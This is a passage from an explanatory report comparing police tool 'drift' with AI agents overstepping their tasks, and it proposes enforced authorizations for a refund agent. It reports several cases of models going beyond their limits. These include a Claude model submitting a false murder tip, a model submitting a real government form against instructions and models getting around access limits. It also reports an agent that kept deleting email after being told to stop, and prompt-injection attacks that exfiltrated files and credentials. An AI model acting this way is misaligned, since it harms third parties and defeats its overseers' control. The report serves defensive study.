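- **What the person was doing** just before the use, in standard categories as well as in the officer's own words.
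- **The number of tools, certified officers and relevant calls,** so that it can calculate rates.
- **All other force,** to show whether the tool replaces something worse or adds to the total.
- **The device's own log.** Tasers store data on each firing, and the Canadian commission wanted the RCMP to compare these with the forms every three months.

The RCMP now collects much of the information needed to detect this drift. According to its *2024 Police Intervention Options Report*, officers must file a form whenever they draw or use a weapon, and supervisors review each form. The form includes a category for improvised weapons, called a "weapon of opportunity." If the same object keeps appearing there, the RCMP can write a rule for it. British police have a similar category. The RCMP reports that its rate of recorded force fell by 34 percent between 2010 and 2024, but that figure covers all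 types of force, so it doesn't show whether officers kept Tasers to their intended purpose.

### What California's annual reports can reveal

The yearly reports that AB 481 requires on police equipment could provide some of these records. San Francisco's report for 2025, for example, lists the seven operational uses of throwable robots separately from training with larger robots, so a reader could notice if a larger robot was sent on a real call the following year.

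But its one-sentence summary of the seven uses does not let anyone outside the department check whether each one fit the approved purpose. The absence of violations is also weak evidence that use has not drifted, because the policy is so broad that officers could start using robots to chase shoplifters without breaking it. And with only seven uses, a rise to ten the next year could easily be chance.

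A table with one row per use would solve most of this and take little work to produce. Each row could list the kind of call, the approved purpose that applied, what the robot did, and whether it touched anyone. Seven rows would fit on half a page, and supervisors could compare the tables from year to year.

Drones that police send to emergency calls, often ahead of officers, need the same kind of table. They mostly carry cameras rather than weapons, so the usual risk is that police will watch people in situations where drones weren't approved. Suppose a city approves them for violent crimes in progress and missing people. If police later fly them to noise complaints, reviewers can find those flights in the dispatch records, because the dispatcher has already noted the type of call. This makes drift easier to measure than with a Taser, where the officer who used it writes the account afterward.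 Reviewers should judge each flight by what the dispatcher knew at launch, so a drone sent to a report of a gunman was within its approved use even if the man turned out to be unarmed.

The relevant measure of drift is how the mix of calls changes within a program. The number of departments with such drones does not measure drift, because each new program may have its own approval.

### Drift and a decision to allow more

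Widening a tool's use can be good. Police might find that a robot approved for armed standoffs also works well for finding lost children, and forbidding that use would help nobody. The change is a considered decision if someone with authority makes it openly, before the practice spreads, and with evidence about the earlier uses. Britain's move beyond armed suspects came close to meeting these conditions. The RCMP also formally authorized its wider rules in a written policy, but it had no usable data on what its officers were doing, so the commission counted the rule changes themselves as creep.

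Timing is harder to judge when practice changes before policy does. EFF says that San Francisco police already use drones in ways their policy does not cover, and the department has proposed a new drone policy. If the city approves it, the same kinds of flights could become authorized. That may be the right outcome, but the Board of Supervisors should first see how many flights broke the old policy and what they were for. Otherwise, officers may learn that they can get a new use approved by starting it before it is authorized.

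A department that widens a rule should say what result it expects and when it will check. In March 2010, Chicago could have stated how many fewer shootings it hoped for and agreed to reconsider if total force rose instead. Ba and Grogger published their findings on both outcomes almost eight years later.

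## How AI agents come to use tools outside their task

Police came to use the tools described so far beyond their original purposes over months or years, as officers' habits and departments' rules changed. An AI agent can go beyond its approved purpose within minutes, because people often connect it to tools that can do far more than the task needs.

### What a credential leaves out

An agent that looks up delivery times for a shop owner needs a browser to read web pages, but the same browser can submit forms, post comments and buy things. An agent that tidies files through a command line, which controls a computer with typed instructions, could also delete the files or send them elsewhere. If the owner connects an email account so that the agent can read orders, the agent can usually send and delete messages too.

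To use such a service, the agent presents a credential, such as a password or a digital token. The service checks that the credential is valid and perhaps that it covers this type of action, but it usually has no record of what the user asked for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid credential is therefore not enough, and that the system must also establish whether the right person authorized this particular action for this task. The paper traces the difficulty to the "confused deputy," an old problem in computer security in which a program uses its own wide authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, a stranger might email the agent an instruction to forward a shop's customer list, which the agent can open and the stranger cannot.

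California's AB 481 requires police to list a robot's authorized uses as well as its capabilities. An AI agent's credential usually covers only what the agent can do. The purpose of that access may appear only in the request the owner typed to the agent, which the service the agent uses, such as email, never receives.

The number of tools makes this harder to manage. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

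*How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from Claude's developer, Anthropic, sorts risks by whether they start with the model, an outsider or the user.

### The agent oversteps to finish its task

In a test on July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled out the site's tip form, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank.

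Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), quoting the news agency AFP, reports that the model's instructions banned it from signing in to sites, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or submitting anything "destructive." A false tip is not clearly on that list, and leaving the name blank is consistent with the ban on personal data. Only the word "destructive" might have covered the tip, and only if the model had identified a false lead in a murder case as harmful. The task was also very broad, because an instruction to do something on a web page allows almost anything the page can do. San Francisco's term "criminal apprehensions" similarly allows almost anything a robot can do during an apprehension.

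Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The 81 days between the tip and that date include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained that nobody had told them for months. They had not noticed the tip because the site's records had it marked as spam and it never reached them. Waiting for complaints would not have uncovered this case, so Anthropic had to check its own records of what the model did.

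Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, groups the cases into four categories: Claude ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind an access restriction, or bypassed limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Outsiders cannot easily check this assessment because Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

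凤凰网's *Anthropic测试中的AI智能体擅自访问政府网站、提交虚假表单，公司已向白宫汇报* (2026), an article in Chinese, quotes Anthropic's description of another case, in which an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by mistake, the model went to the website that normally hosts the form and submitted the real one, despite explicit instructions not to submit it. The article adds that Anthropic found these incidents after it began reviewing its models' actions in July, when OpenAI had disclosed that its own technology had attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup.

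Fortune reports that Anthropic calls most of the behavior "persistence," meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping." The practice form fits this description well. The model behaved like an officer who improvises because the standard tool has failed, except that no rule allowed it to improvise and it had time to ask. The murder tip fits less well, because the model seems to have roughly followed a careless task description.

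More capable models may not stop agents from using tools outside their task. Anthropic says these models make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. It notified each agency involved and briefed the White House, which, according to Prokerala, directed AI companies to secure their systems. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police officials met with Anthropic representatives. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access is more dependable than changing the training because it works even if the model misjudges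 a situation. But it protects outsiders only from Anthropic's tests, and many customers need agents that can use the live web.

Agents have also overstepped when working for ordinary users. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting." The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction to confirm was a request to the model, and no software outside the model enforced it.

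### Planted text redirects the agent

Prompt injection can redirect an agent even when every permission works as its designers intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can open only the folders its user selects, and a network filter limits the addresses it can contact. Anthropic describes a weakness, reported by an outside party, in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded those files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to work.

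Anthropic had thought of the filter's list as a set of safe destinations. It now thinks of each entry as permission to use every function at that address, and it changed the filter to reject requests made with anyone else's credentials. San Francisco's list of occasions for using a robot has a similar flaw.

The planted text can also arrive through the user. In a February 2026 security exercise, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step was for Claude to copy login credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeated runs.

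That result shows how reliably one well-made prompt worked, not how often attacks succeed in general. Anthropic reports that in a prompt injection test, single attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time. The rate rose to 5 or 6 percent when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. The attack in the exercise was harder to defend against because the model's defenses depend on what the user wants, and the user had supplied the instruction. A block on sending data to unknown addresses would have worked no matter who wrote the prompt.

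### The user widens the job

An agent's job can also grow through a series of reasonable requests. Suppose the shop owner connects an email account so an agent can sort incoming orders. A month later the owner asks it to answer complaints, and then connects the payment account so it can issue refunds. The owner never revisits the original permissions. An agent that reads mail from strangers can now also pay out money, although nobody decided this combination was safe.

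The Canadian police made the same kind of mistake when they loosened their Taser rules step by step without studying the effects. The shop owner may have less reason to review each change, because the agent already has most of the access it needs and assigning it a new job takes only one more sentence.

A tool can also change without any new request. Someone who installs a tool on their own computer can inspect it and keep the same version, but Anthropic warns that a tool running on another company's servers can change its behavior at any time after the user approves it. The user's existing permission can then allow more than it did when they gave it.

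A company can still widen an agent's access after careful consideration. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, and that such access is now routine. Its article explains the tradeoff and the limits the company places on the agent's environment, an assessment the shop owner did not make.

### How agents get permission now

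Current systems use four main methods, often in combination.

| Method | Who decides | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed access scopes | The user or an administrator | On connecting an account | Broad levels such as "read" or "write" do not record the task |
| Approval prompts | The user | Before each action | Frequent prompts take effort, and people may stop reading them |
| User-written rules | The user | In advance | A rule may not fit a later case |
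| Automatic approval | An AI model | Before each action | The model misses some harmful actions, and its reasons can be hard to see |

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex combine reusable rules and automatic review with a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 systems, nearly all from research papers, that let individual users set limits on an agent. It found three recurring aims: little work for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that does not depend on an AI model's judgment. None of the systems fully achieved all three. Twelve reduced the user's work, such as by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the user's request. Of those twelve, five also had enforcement without AI and two had formally defined rules, but none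 had both.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These tended either to ask the user constantly or to let a model approve actions with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve any in advance. They also found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates. This was a serious gap because a browser is one of the most general tools an agent can have. However, unlike most of the research systems, the commercial agents let users change permissions later, which users need to do when a job grows.

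The survey shows what choices these designs offer, but it did not measure whether any of them protects people. Six of the 21 systems had no description of the attack they were meant to stop, which makes them hard to compare. The commercial products could not be inspected, and companies may have changed them since June.

### Testing rules that users write

Yan tested three of these methods in August 2026 with 113 adults in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day that included email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterward. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

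One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
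|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than people who approved actions one at a time. They blocked 14.5 points fewer than the automatic-review group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups still reported feeling in control.

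The rules protected people poorly mainly because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts they saw for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

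A user may welcome an unrequested action, so approving one is not always a mistake. At least 84 percent of each group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The approval rates at prompts are still 32, 40 and 61 percent without that call, so it does not explain the gap.

People who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so those who did see prompts may have been more permissive from the start. This could explain part of the higher approval rate among rule-writers, but not why they blocked fewer actions overall, because the overall figure includes everything their "never" rules stopped.

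Written rules were still of some use in the experiment. A "never" rule blocked every action it covered, including 31 unrequested ones, though it also blocked 11 that the tasks required. For private information, "never" would have stopped both unrequested actions without hindering the task, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants could not know this in advance, and narrower categories might have made them more willing to choose "never". The study lasted about eleven minutes and put nobody's real money or messages at risk. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

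Rules like these also need software that can identify which tools spend money or delete things. In a separate test, Yan had a model classify tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. A simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked. The model also could not distinguish a harmless use of a general-purpose tool from a risky one, because it classified the tool rather than each call. A browser or command line poses the same difficulty for a fixed access scope.

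### What a 93 percent approval rate means

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts. It says people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. This is plausible, but the approval rate alone does not prove it, because most prompts may be for actions the user wants.

Yan's first group illustrates the problem. They approved 94 percent of the actions the tasks required and 40 percent of the unrequested ones. If only 2 percent of prompts concerned unrequested actions, people who behaved this way would approve

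0.98 × 94% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 93%

of all prompts. The same figure could therefore come from people who refuse most unrequested actions or from people who click "yes" without reading. Claude Code's users are mostly developers and may behave differently from Yan's participants, so this calculation shows only what is possible. To measure inattention, a company would need to know how often people approve actions they should refuse, and whether that rate rises as prompts accumulate.

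In Anthropic's other usage data, experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step. That could help them catch an agent that gradually strays from its task, but they might not stop it before it sends an email it shouldn't.

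Anthropic has since cut the number of prompts by 84 percent by adding a sandbox to Claude Code in which the agent can work freely. An automatic mode now approves safer actions and catches about 83 percent of what Anthropic calls "overeager" behavior before it happens. The automatic reviewer in Yan's study did better on its small set of actions. It referred all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who then approved 46 percent of them.

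## Writing an authorization for an AI agent

Neither approval prompts nor credentials reliably keep an agent to its task, so the owner needs a written authorization before the agent starts work and software that enforces it on every tool call. Police rules offer a lesson for each step of writing the authorization, but each lesson applies only in part.

Suppose the owner of a small online kitchen goods shop wants an agent to handle refund requests that arrive by email. The agent can use the order records, the shop's email account and a payment tool. On a normal day the shop pays about ten refunds averaging $40, or $400 in total.

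### Class each tool by its worst effect

In *Edrei*, the judges assessed the loudspeaker by its effect on people, not by its name. The owner should assess "email" and "payments" the same way, by writing down the worst thing each tool could do with the credential the agent will actually hold.

| Tool | Worst effect with the shop's ordinary login | Narrower credential | Worst effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
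| Order records | Copies or alters every customer's details | Read one order at a time, by order number | Reveals orders to the wrong people |
| Email | Writes to anyone in the shop's name; opens password-reset links for other accounts | Read one folder; reply only to the address on the order | Sends a customer false or harmful text |
| Payment tool | Moves the shop's balance to a stranger's bank account | Refund past purchases to the card that paid | Refunds many purchases that should stand |

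Tools can also be riskier in combination than separately. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, where no rule forbids either action alone. The shop's agent could leak the customer list this way, so the owner should classify the records and the email account as a pair.

Police can rarely make a device less capable, though Los Angeles did so with its flashlights. The owner can often get an AI agent a narrower credential in minutes and should do that before classifying the agent's tools.

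### State the purpose and refuse everything else

This step follows California's AB 481, which requires police to get new approval for any unlisted use. "Handle refunds" would be as broad as San Francisco's "criminal apprehensions," since it would let an agent refund an order nobody complained about. A better purpose is to refund customers who ask within 30 days of delivery, for items on their own orders, to the card they paid with.

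A police officer can apply a rule's stated purpose to a case nobody foresaw. Software can check only what someone has turned into data, such as the delivery date, the order number and the amount. It cannot check whether a mug arrived broken. The model has to judge that, and the owner should set the limits expecting it to be wrong sometimes.

Developers who want an agent to refuse unlisted uses have to add some of the checks themselves, because common software for building agents does not fully do this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits, and of a toolkit for the payment company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can use. By default, none checks a call's amount or recipient against a policy before running it, though developers can add such a check. In a demonstration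 with a mock shop, LangChain ran a call that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's.

Mellafe Zuvic's own program, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools and refuses a call unless it passes every check that applies:

1. The tool is on the list.
2. Restricted values, such as the recipient's account, are on an approved list.
3. The amount is a real number between zero and a ceiling.
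4. The call carries a unique code, which helps prevent the same payment from running twice.

An early version had a bug. It rejected an amount only if it was above the ceiling, so the special value "not a number" passed, because a computer evaluates that comparison as false. The corrected version accepts an amount only if it is within the permitted range, so anything strange fails. The same principle applies to the whole authorization. The software should allow an action only if it finds permission for it, rather than whenever it finds no prohibition.

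ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared tricks in one test. In another, an attacking model was given the reason for each refusal and adjusted over 40 rounds, and ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorized calls. These are small tests by the program's author. ScopeGate depends on the rule that no part of the policy may come from a model's output. Without that rule, planted text that can change a call could also change the limit.

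AB 481 works only if police obey it, whereas this kind of software works even when the model does not follow its instructions. The software can block messages to strangers, but it cannot easily distinguish a false promise from a polite reply because it is poor at judging free text.

### Limit the total as well as each refund

Suppose the owner limits each refund to $100. An attacker, or a mistake in the agent's reasoning, could still cause the agent to issue 200 refunds of $99, which are each within the limit but together cost $19,800. Sending refunds only to the original card makes theft harder, but the shop still loses the money.

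ScopeGate alone would not prevent this, because it compares each payment with the ceiling and its published algorithm keeps no running total. The unique codes don't help either, because refunds on 200 different orders are separate payments.

The owner needs a second test. If *a* is the new refund and *S* is the sum of automatic refunds in the past 24 hours, the software should allow the refund only if

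a ≤ $100 and S + a ≤ $500.

Five refunds of $99 go through, for a total of $495. A sixth would bring the total to $594, so the software blocks it and halts automatic refunds until the owner has reviewed the day's payments. The limit is a little above the shop's usual total of $400, so it should rarely interrupt legitimate refunds.

The details of the count matter:

- **Time.** If the count resets at midnight, the agent could pay $495 just before and $495 just after. A rolling 24-hour period prevents that.
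- **Payments in progress.** Suppose the total is $420 and two $70 refunds arrive together. If the software checks both before recording either, both pass and the total reaches $560. It has to reserve the money before it sends the payment.
- **Copies of the agent.** If ten copies each have their own $500 limit, the shop's real limit is $5,000.
- **Splitting.** The $100 limit should apply to each order. Otherwise the agent could pay a $180 refund as two of $90.

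An attacker can use up a total limit and make honest customers wait. A product recall would exceed the limit within hours, but the owner can raise it for a stated period. The limit also doesn't stop slow fraud, such as one false refund a day.

An authorization should also limit the total amount of information the agent can read. An agent that may look up any order can assemble the whole customer list one lookup at a time. Surapani and colleagues name this accumulation as one of the two main gaps in current systems, because individually permitted reads can add up to knowledge that nobody authorized. A cap of 40 lookups a day is crude, but it would keep the agent from copying thousands of records overnight.

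Police rules mostly apply to one use of force at a time, so a rise in total uses of force can go unnoticed, like the one that followed Chicago's new Tasers. Researchers found that rise years later, but an agent can issue 200 refunds in minutes, so a limit on its total refunds has to block any excess before the money is sent.

### Reserve a person's approval for a few decisions

Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the check to the risk. The agent could make low-risk reads by itself, the service would check medium-risk actions, and a person would approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If the shop applied this literally, its owner would have to approve about ten refunds and at least ten replies every day. When prompted, people in Yan's experiment approved many actions they had not requested, and an owner who gets 20 prompts a day might well do the same.

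Small refunds that meet every condition should therefore go through automatically. The owner should approve refunds above $100, a second refund to the same customer within 90 days, and any request that conflicts with the order record. The owner might then get one or two prompts a day.

A prompt that reads only "Allow this refund?" gives the owner little to judge. It should show the order, the amount, the customer's exact words and the reason the request needs approval, and let the owner change the amount. The order details should come straight from the records, because planted text could distort the agent's summary. Philadelphia's mayor approved the MOVE bomb without a proper test of the fire risk. For the shop, the main risk is fraud, so the owner needs to see the evidence of it. But the owner decides on refunds every day, and is more likely to stop paying attention than a mayor who might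 face a decision like the bombing once in a career.

### Decide what the agent does when no approved tool works

Suppose a refund fails because the customer has closed the card they paid with. The agent still has email, so it could ask for the customer's bank details or promise a gift voucher. A police officer could improvise under a clause like Austin's if standard tools seemed ineffective. The agent should instead stop work on the request, report what failed and pass the request to the owner.

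The wording of a refusal can encourage an agent to work around the rule. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against written rules. When the system blocks a call, it sends the agent a default message to "try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task." This is useful after an attack, because the agent can drop the attacker's instruction and finish the real job. But after a refused $180 refund, the same message could lead the agent to try two refunds of $90. Progent can also be set to end the run or ask the user, and either is better for payments.

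Police may improvise because someone could die in the seconds it takes to ask permission, and because the officer answers for the choice afterward. Neither reason applies to an agent handling an ordinary refund. The customer can wait until morning, and nobody can discipline or sue the agent, so the owner bears the cost of a choice they did not make. An emergency exception would also help attackers, since anyone can falsely claim in an email that a request is urgent.

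But stopping can do harm too. Suppose a customer writes at 2 a.m. that one of the shop's electric kettles has caught fire, and 300 other people have bought the same model. The agent is authorized to reply only to that customer. If it waits until the owner wakes up, another kettle could catch fire. If it warns all 300 buyers, it could prevent a fire or spread a false alarm that a competitor invented. In a hospital or a power plant, a pause of a few minutes could do more harm than either mistake. Owners also can't foresee every useful action, as the deputies with the magnet drone showed.

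The best compromise is to list in advance a few emergency actions that would do little harm if the report were false. The shop's agent could send the customer a fixed safety message and set off an alarm on the phones of the owner and a deputy. A person would then decide whether to warn the other buyers. This will sometimes delay a useful action, but an agent that can wake its owner usually has time to ask. Where a delay could kill someone, the operator should keep a person on call and define a safe state for the equipment, instead of giving the agent a general right to improvise.

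AI developers have also written rules on scope for their models. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, a scope is an agreement about which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. Each scope also needs an end point, after which the model stops unless someone renews the scope. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies more on professional judgment. Under it, Claude should stay within what it has been asked and authorized to do, but should also look for ways to avoid delays while waiting for people, for example by making its choices reversible. It should take special care just before a destructive action. If it cannot do a task without getting around a safeguard, it should report that.

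Under both sets of rules, the refund agent should report the closed card. OpenAI's rules are closer to a written authorization with an expiry date, while Anthropic's give more help with a case like the kettle, where waiting has a downside. Neither set can replace outside enforcement, because a model may disobey, as Anthropic's research model did when it submitted the real government form.

### Provide a stop

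The means of stopping an agent has to work outside the model, because the agent may continue after being told to stop, as it did when it kept deleting the researcher's email. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, using software that keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and attaches them only to calls that pass a check. The owner of such a system can cut off access without the agent's cooperation.

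The software should also stop the agent automatically when something unplanned happens, such as a burst of refused calls, just as approval for an improvised police tool should end when the tool has an unplanned effect. But stopping an agent can leave work half done. If a payment has been sent but not recorded, the next person or agent to open the request may pay it again. The stop should therefore block new payments at once but let the software finish recording those already sent.

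### The finished authorization

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Refund customers who ask by email within 30 days of delivery, for items on their own orders |
| Order records | Read one order at a time; at most 40 orders in any 24 hours |
| Email | Read the refunds folder; reply only to the address on the order; no attachments or forwarding |
| Payment tool | Refund only to the card that paid; no other payments and no changes to account settings |
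| Any other tool or use | Refused |
| Limit per order | $100 without approval, and never more than the customer paid |
| Limit on the total | $500 of automatic refunds in any 24 hours, across all copies of the agent and including payments in progress |
| The owner approves | Refunds above $100; a second refund to the same customer within 90 days; requests that conflict with the order record |
| If no approved tool works | Stop work on the request, report the reason and pass it to the owner; do not split the refund or offer a substitute |
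| Emergency | If a customer reports a fire, an injury or a similar danger, send the fixed safety message and alert the owner and deputy |
| Stop | The owner or deputy can switch off the agent's access at any time; software does so after five refused calls in an hour, and halts automatic refunds when one would exceed the total limit |
| Changes and expiry | Only the owner may change these rules; they expire after 90 days unless the owner renews them |

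Under these rules, a $45 refund for a broken kettle goes through automatically, while a request for $180 goes to the owner. Someone who emails to ask for the customer list won't get it, even if they fool the model, because the agent can write only to the address on an order and can open only 40 orders a day.

### Narrowing permission to each request

The finished authorization grants the same powers all day. If the owner asks the agent how many refunds the shop paid last week, the agent could still issue refunds while it looks up the answer. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose a way to narrow its powers to the request at hand. Their software, a gateway between the agent and its tools, works in four steps:

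1. It turns the user's request into a short-lived record, which they call an intent certificate. The record states the permitted types of action, the items and amounts involved, and when it expires. Only the user's own message can create it, so text in an attachment or a web page cannot.
2. It derives a policy for the session from that record. The policy can take away rights the agent already has but cannot add any.
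3. It hides the tools that the request does not call for.
4. It checks each call and its contents against the record. It refuses a call that does not fit or asks the user to clarify. A call that fits but is risky becomes a draft or waits for confirmation.

Zhu and Wang write the second step as

P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a),

where *u* is the request, *a* is the connected application, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than." If the owner types "refund $45 on order 1042," the record would allow one refund of up to $45 on that order. The gateway would reject a refund of $54, even though the shop's standing limit is $100.

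The shop has to be careful about whose request counts. Most of the messages that start a refund come from customers, who are outsiders to the system. If a customer's email could create the record, the customer would be authorizing the agent. For refunds that customers request, the record has to come from the owner's standing instruction.

Zhu and Wang tested the full system with three open-weight models, running each model three times on each of 34 invented tasks, for a total of 306 trials. Of these, 198 involved an attack, a mismatch or an ambiguous request.

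| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| Unsafe action completed | 0 of 198 |
| Unsafe action accepted as a draft | 40 of 198 |
| Legitimate task completed without review | 0 of 108 |
| Legitimate task that produced a draft for review | 36 of 108 |

The zero in the first row is weaker evidence for the new layer than it looks, because Zhu and Wang did not run the same models without that layer, and the older gateway underneath already turned risky changes into drafts. In a separate scripted test, the gateway alone completed no unsafe actions. The new layer helped in that test by hiding unneeded high-risk tools and rejecting calls that did not fit the request, provided it had a correct record to work from.

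Producing that record is the weak point. In another test, the models identified the type of action in 73 to 85 percent of requests but the exact items in only 18 to 58 percent. Of the 40 unsafe drafts, 24 had an inflated amount that got through because the record's limits were missing or too loose. In the shop example, a record that listed "refund, order 1042" but omitted the $45 would let the agent refund the whole order, up to the standing limit.

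A draft moves no money, but someone still has to catch its errors. Zhu and Wang rescored their results with stricter checks on amounts and items, which eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but cut the useful ones from 36 to 15. They wrote those checks after seeing the failures, so the checks may do worse on new tasks. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may interpret requests better. The owner could avoid most of the problem by selecting the order and typing the amount into a form, which leaves little for a model to interpret.

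### Progent, MiniScope and delegation

Progent also starts from the user's request. A model drafts rules about which tools the agent may call and with what contents, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program compares the old and new rules using logic instead of a model. The new rules take effect at once if they permit only calls that the old ones permitted. Otherwise, someone has to approve them.

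Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent, even though the test assumed a careless user who approved every expansion. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 percent of rule changes needed approval, so the reviewer would have little to do. Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permitted calls, such as a dishonest customer's plausible story about a broken mug.

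MiniScope works with the permission levels that services such as Gmail already offer. The agent starts with no access and submits a plan, and the software calculates the smallest set of permissions the plan needs. The user can then allow them once, for the session or always. This follows the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, which advises starting with minimal access and requesting more when needed.

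The smallest set of permissions can be hard to define. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations can run under more than one permission. MiniScope weights each permission by how many operations it unlocks, then picks the set with the lowest total weight. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether there is only one best answer. Counting operations can also mislead, because one permission to delete a mailbox may be worse than ten to read calendar labels. Still, the calculation is more reliable than asking a model to choose. According to Zhu and colleagues, proprietary models found the smallest set only 70 to 83 percent of the time, and open-source models 20 to 34 percent.

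*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) covers agents that pass work to other agents. Under its framework, a user can limit a delegation by time, conditions, resources, or the number of times agents may pass it on. A delegation can also require approval from several people. An agent can open a file only if its authority traces back to a user who may open that file and the agent's current session also covers it. If a shop owner delegates access to the order records for one hour, that access ends after the hour even if the agent is still working.

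| System | What it checks | Would it stop the 200th refund of $99? |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | The tool and the contents of one call | No, if the rules allow refunds up to $100 |
| MiniScope | Whether a granted permission covers the tool | No, once the user has granted refunds; it does not check amounts |
| Ibrahim and Li's framework | The user's delegation and the session's scope | Only if other software tracks the total and supplies it as a condition |

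The shop's owner could use a calculation like MiniScope's to help choose narrow credentials, and rules like Progent's to check the order and amount on each call. If the agent hands work to a second agent, the owner could forbid the second agent to pass it on. The shop would still need its own counter for the $500 total.

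## Keeping an AI agent's tools to their approved purpose

The refund agent's written authorization describes the job as the owner saw it at the time. Customers then ask for things nobody foresaw, the shop connects more tools, and the developer releases a new model. To keep the agent to its purpose, the owner has to keep logging each tool call, sampling and classifying the calls, tracking the share outside the purpose, reviewing the exceptions, and removing or formally approving each new use.

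### Log each call with its stated purpose

The Canadian police could not measure how far Taser use had drifted, partly because officers left many forms unfiled. An agent's owner can avoid that problem, because the software that passes calls to the tools can record every one. That software should write the log, and the agent should have no way to edit it. Each entry needs:

- the tool, the exact contents of the call, the time and the result;
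- the request behind the call and the rule that allowed it;
- the purpose the agent gave;
- which copy of the agent made the call, and on whose behalf;
- what outside text the agent had read before making it.

The last item is easy to leave out. Surapani and colleagues separate the chain of authority (who delegated what to whom) from the history of the content (where the text that prompted the action came from). A $95 refund can trace back properly to the owner's standing instruction even though a sentence planted in a customer's email prompted it. A reviewer who sees only the chain of authority would approve the refund.

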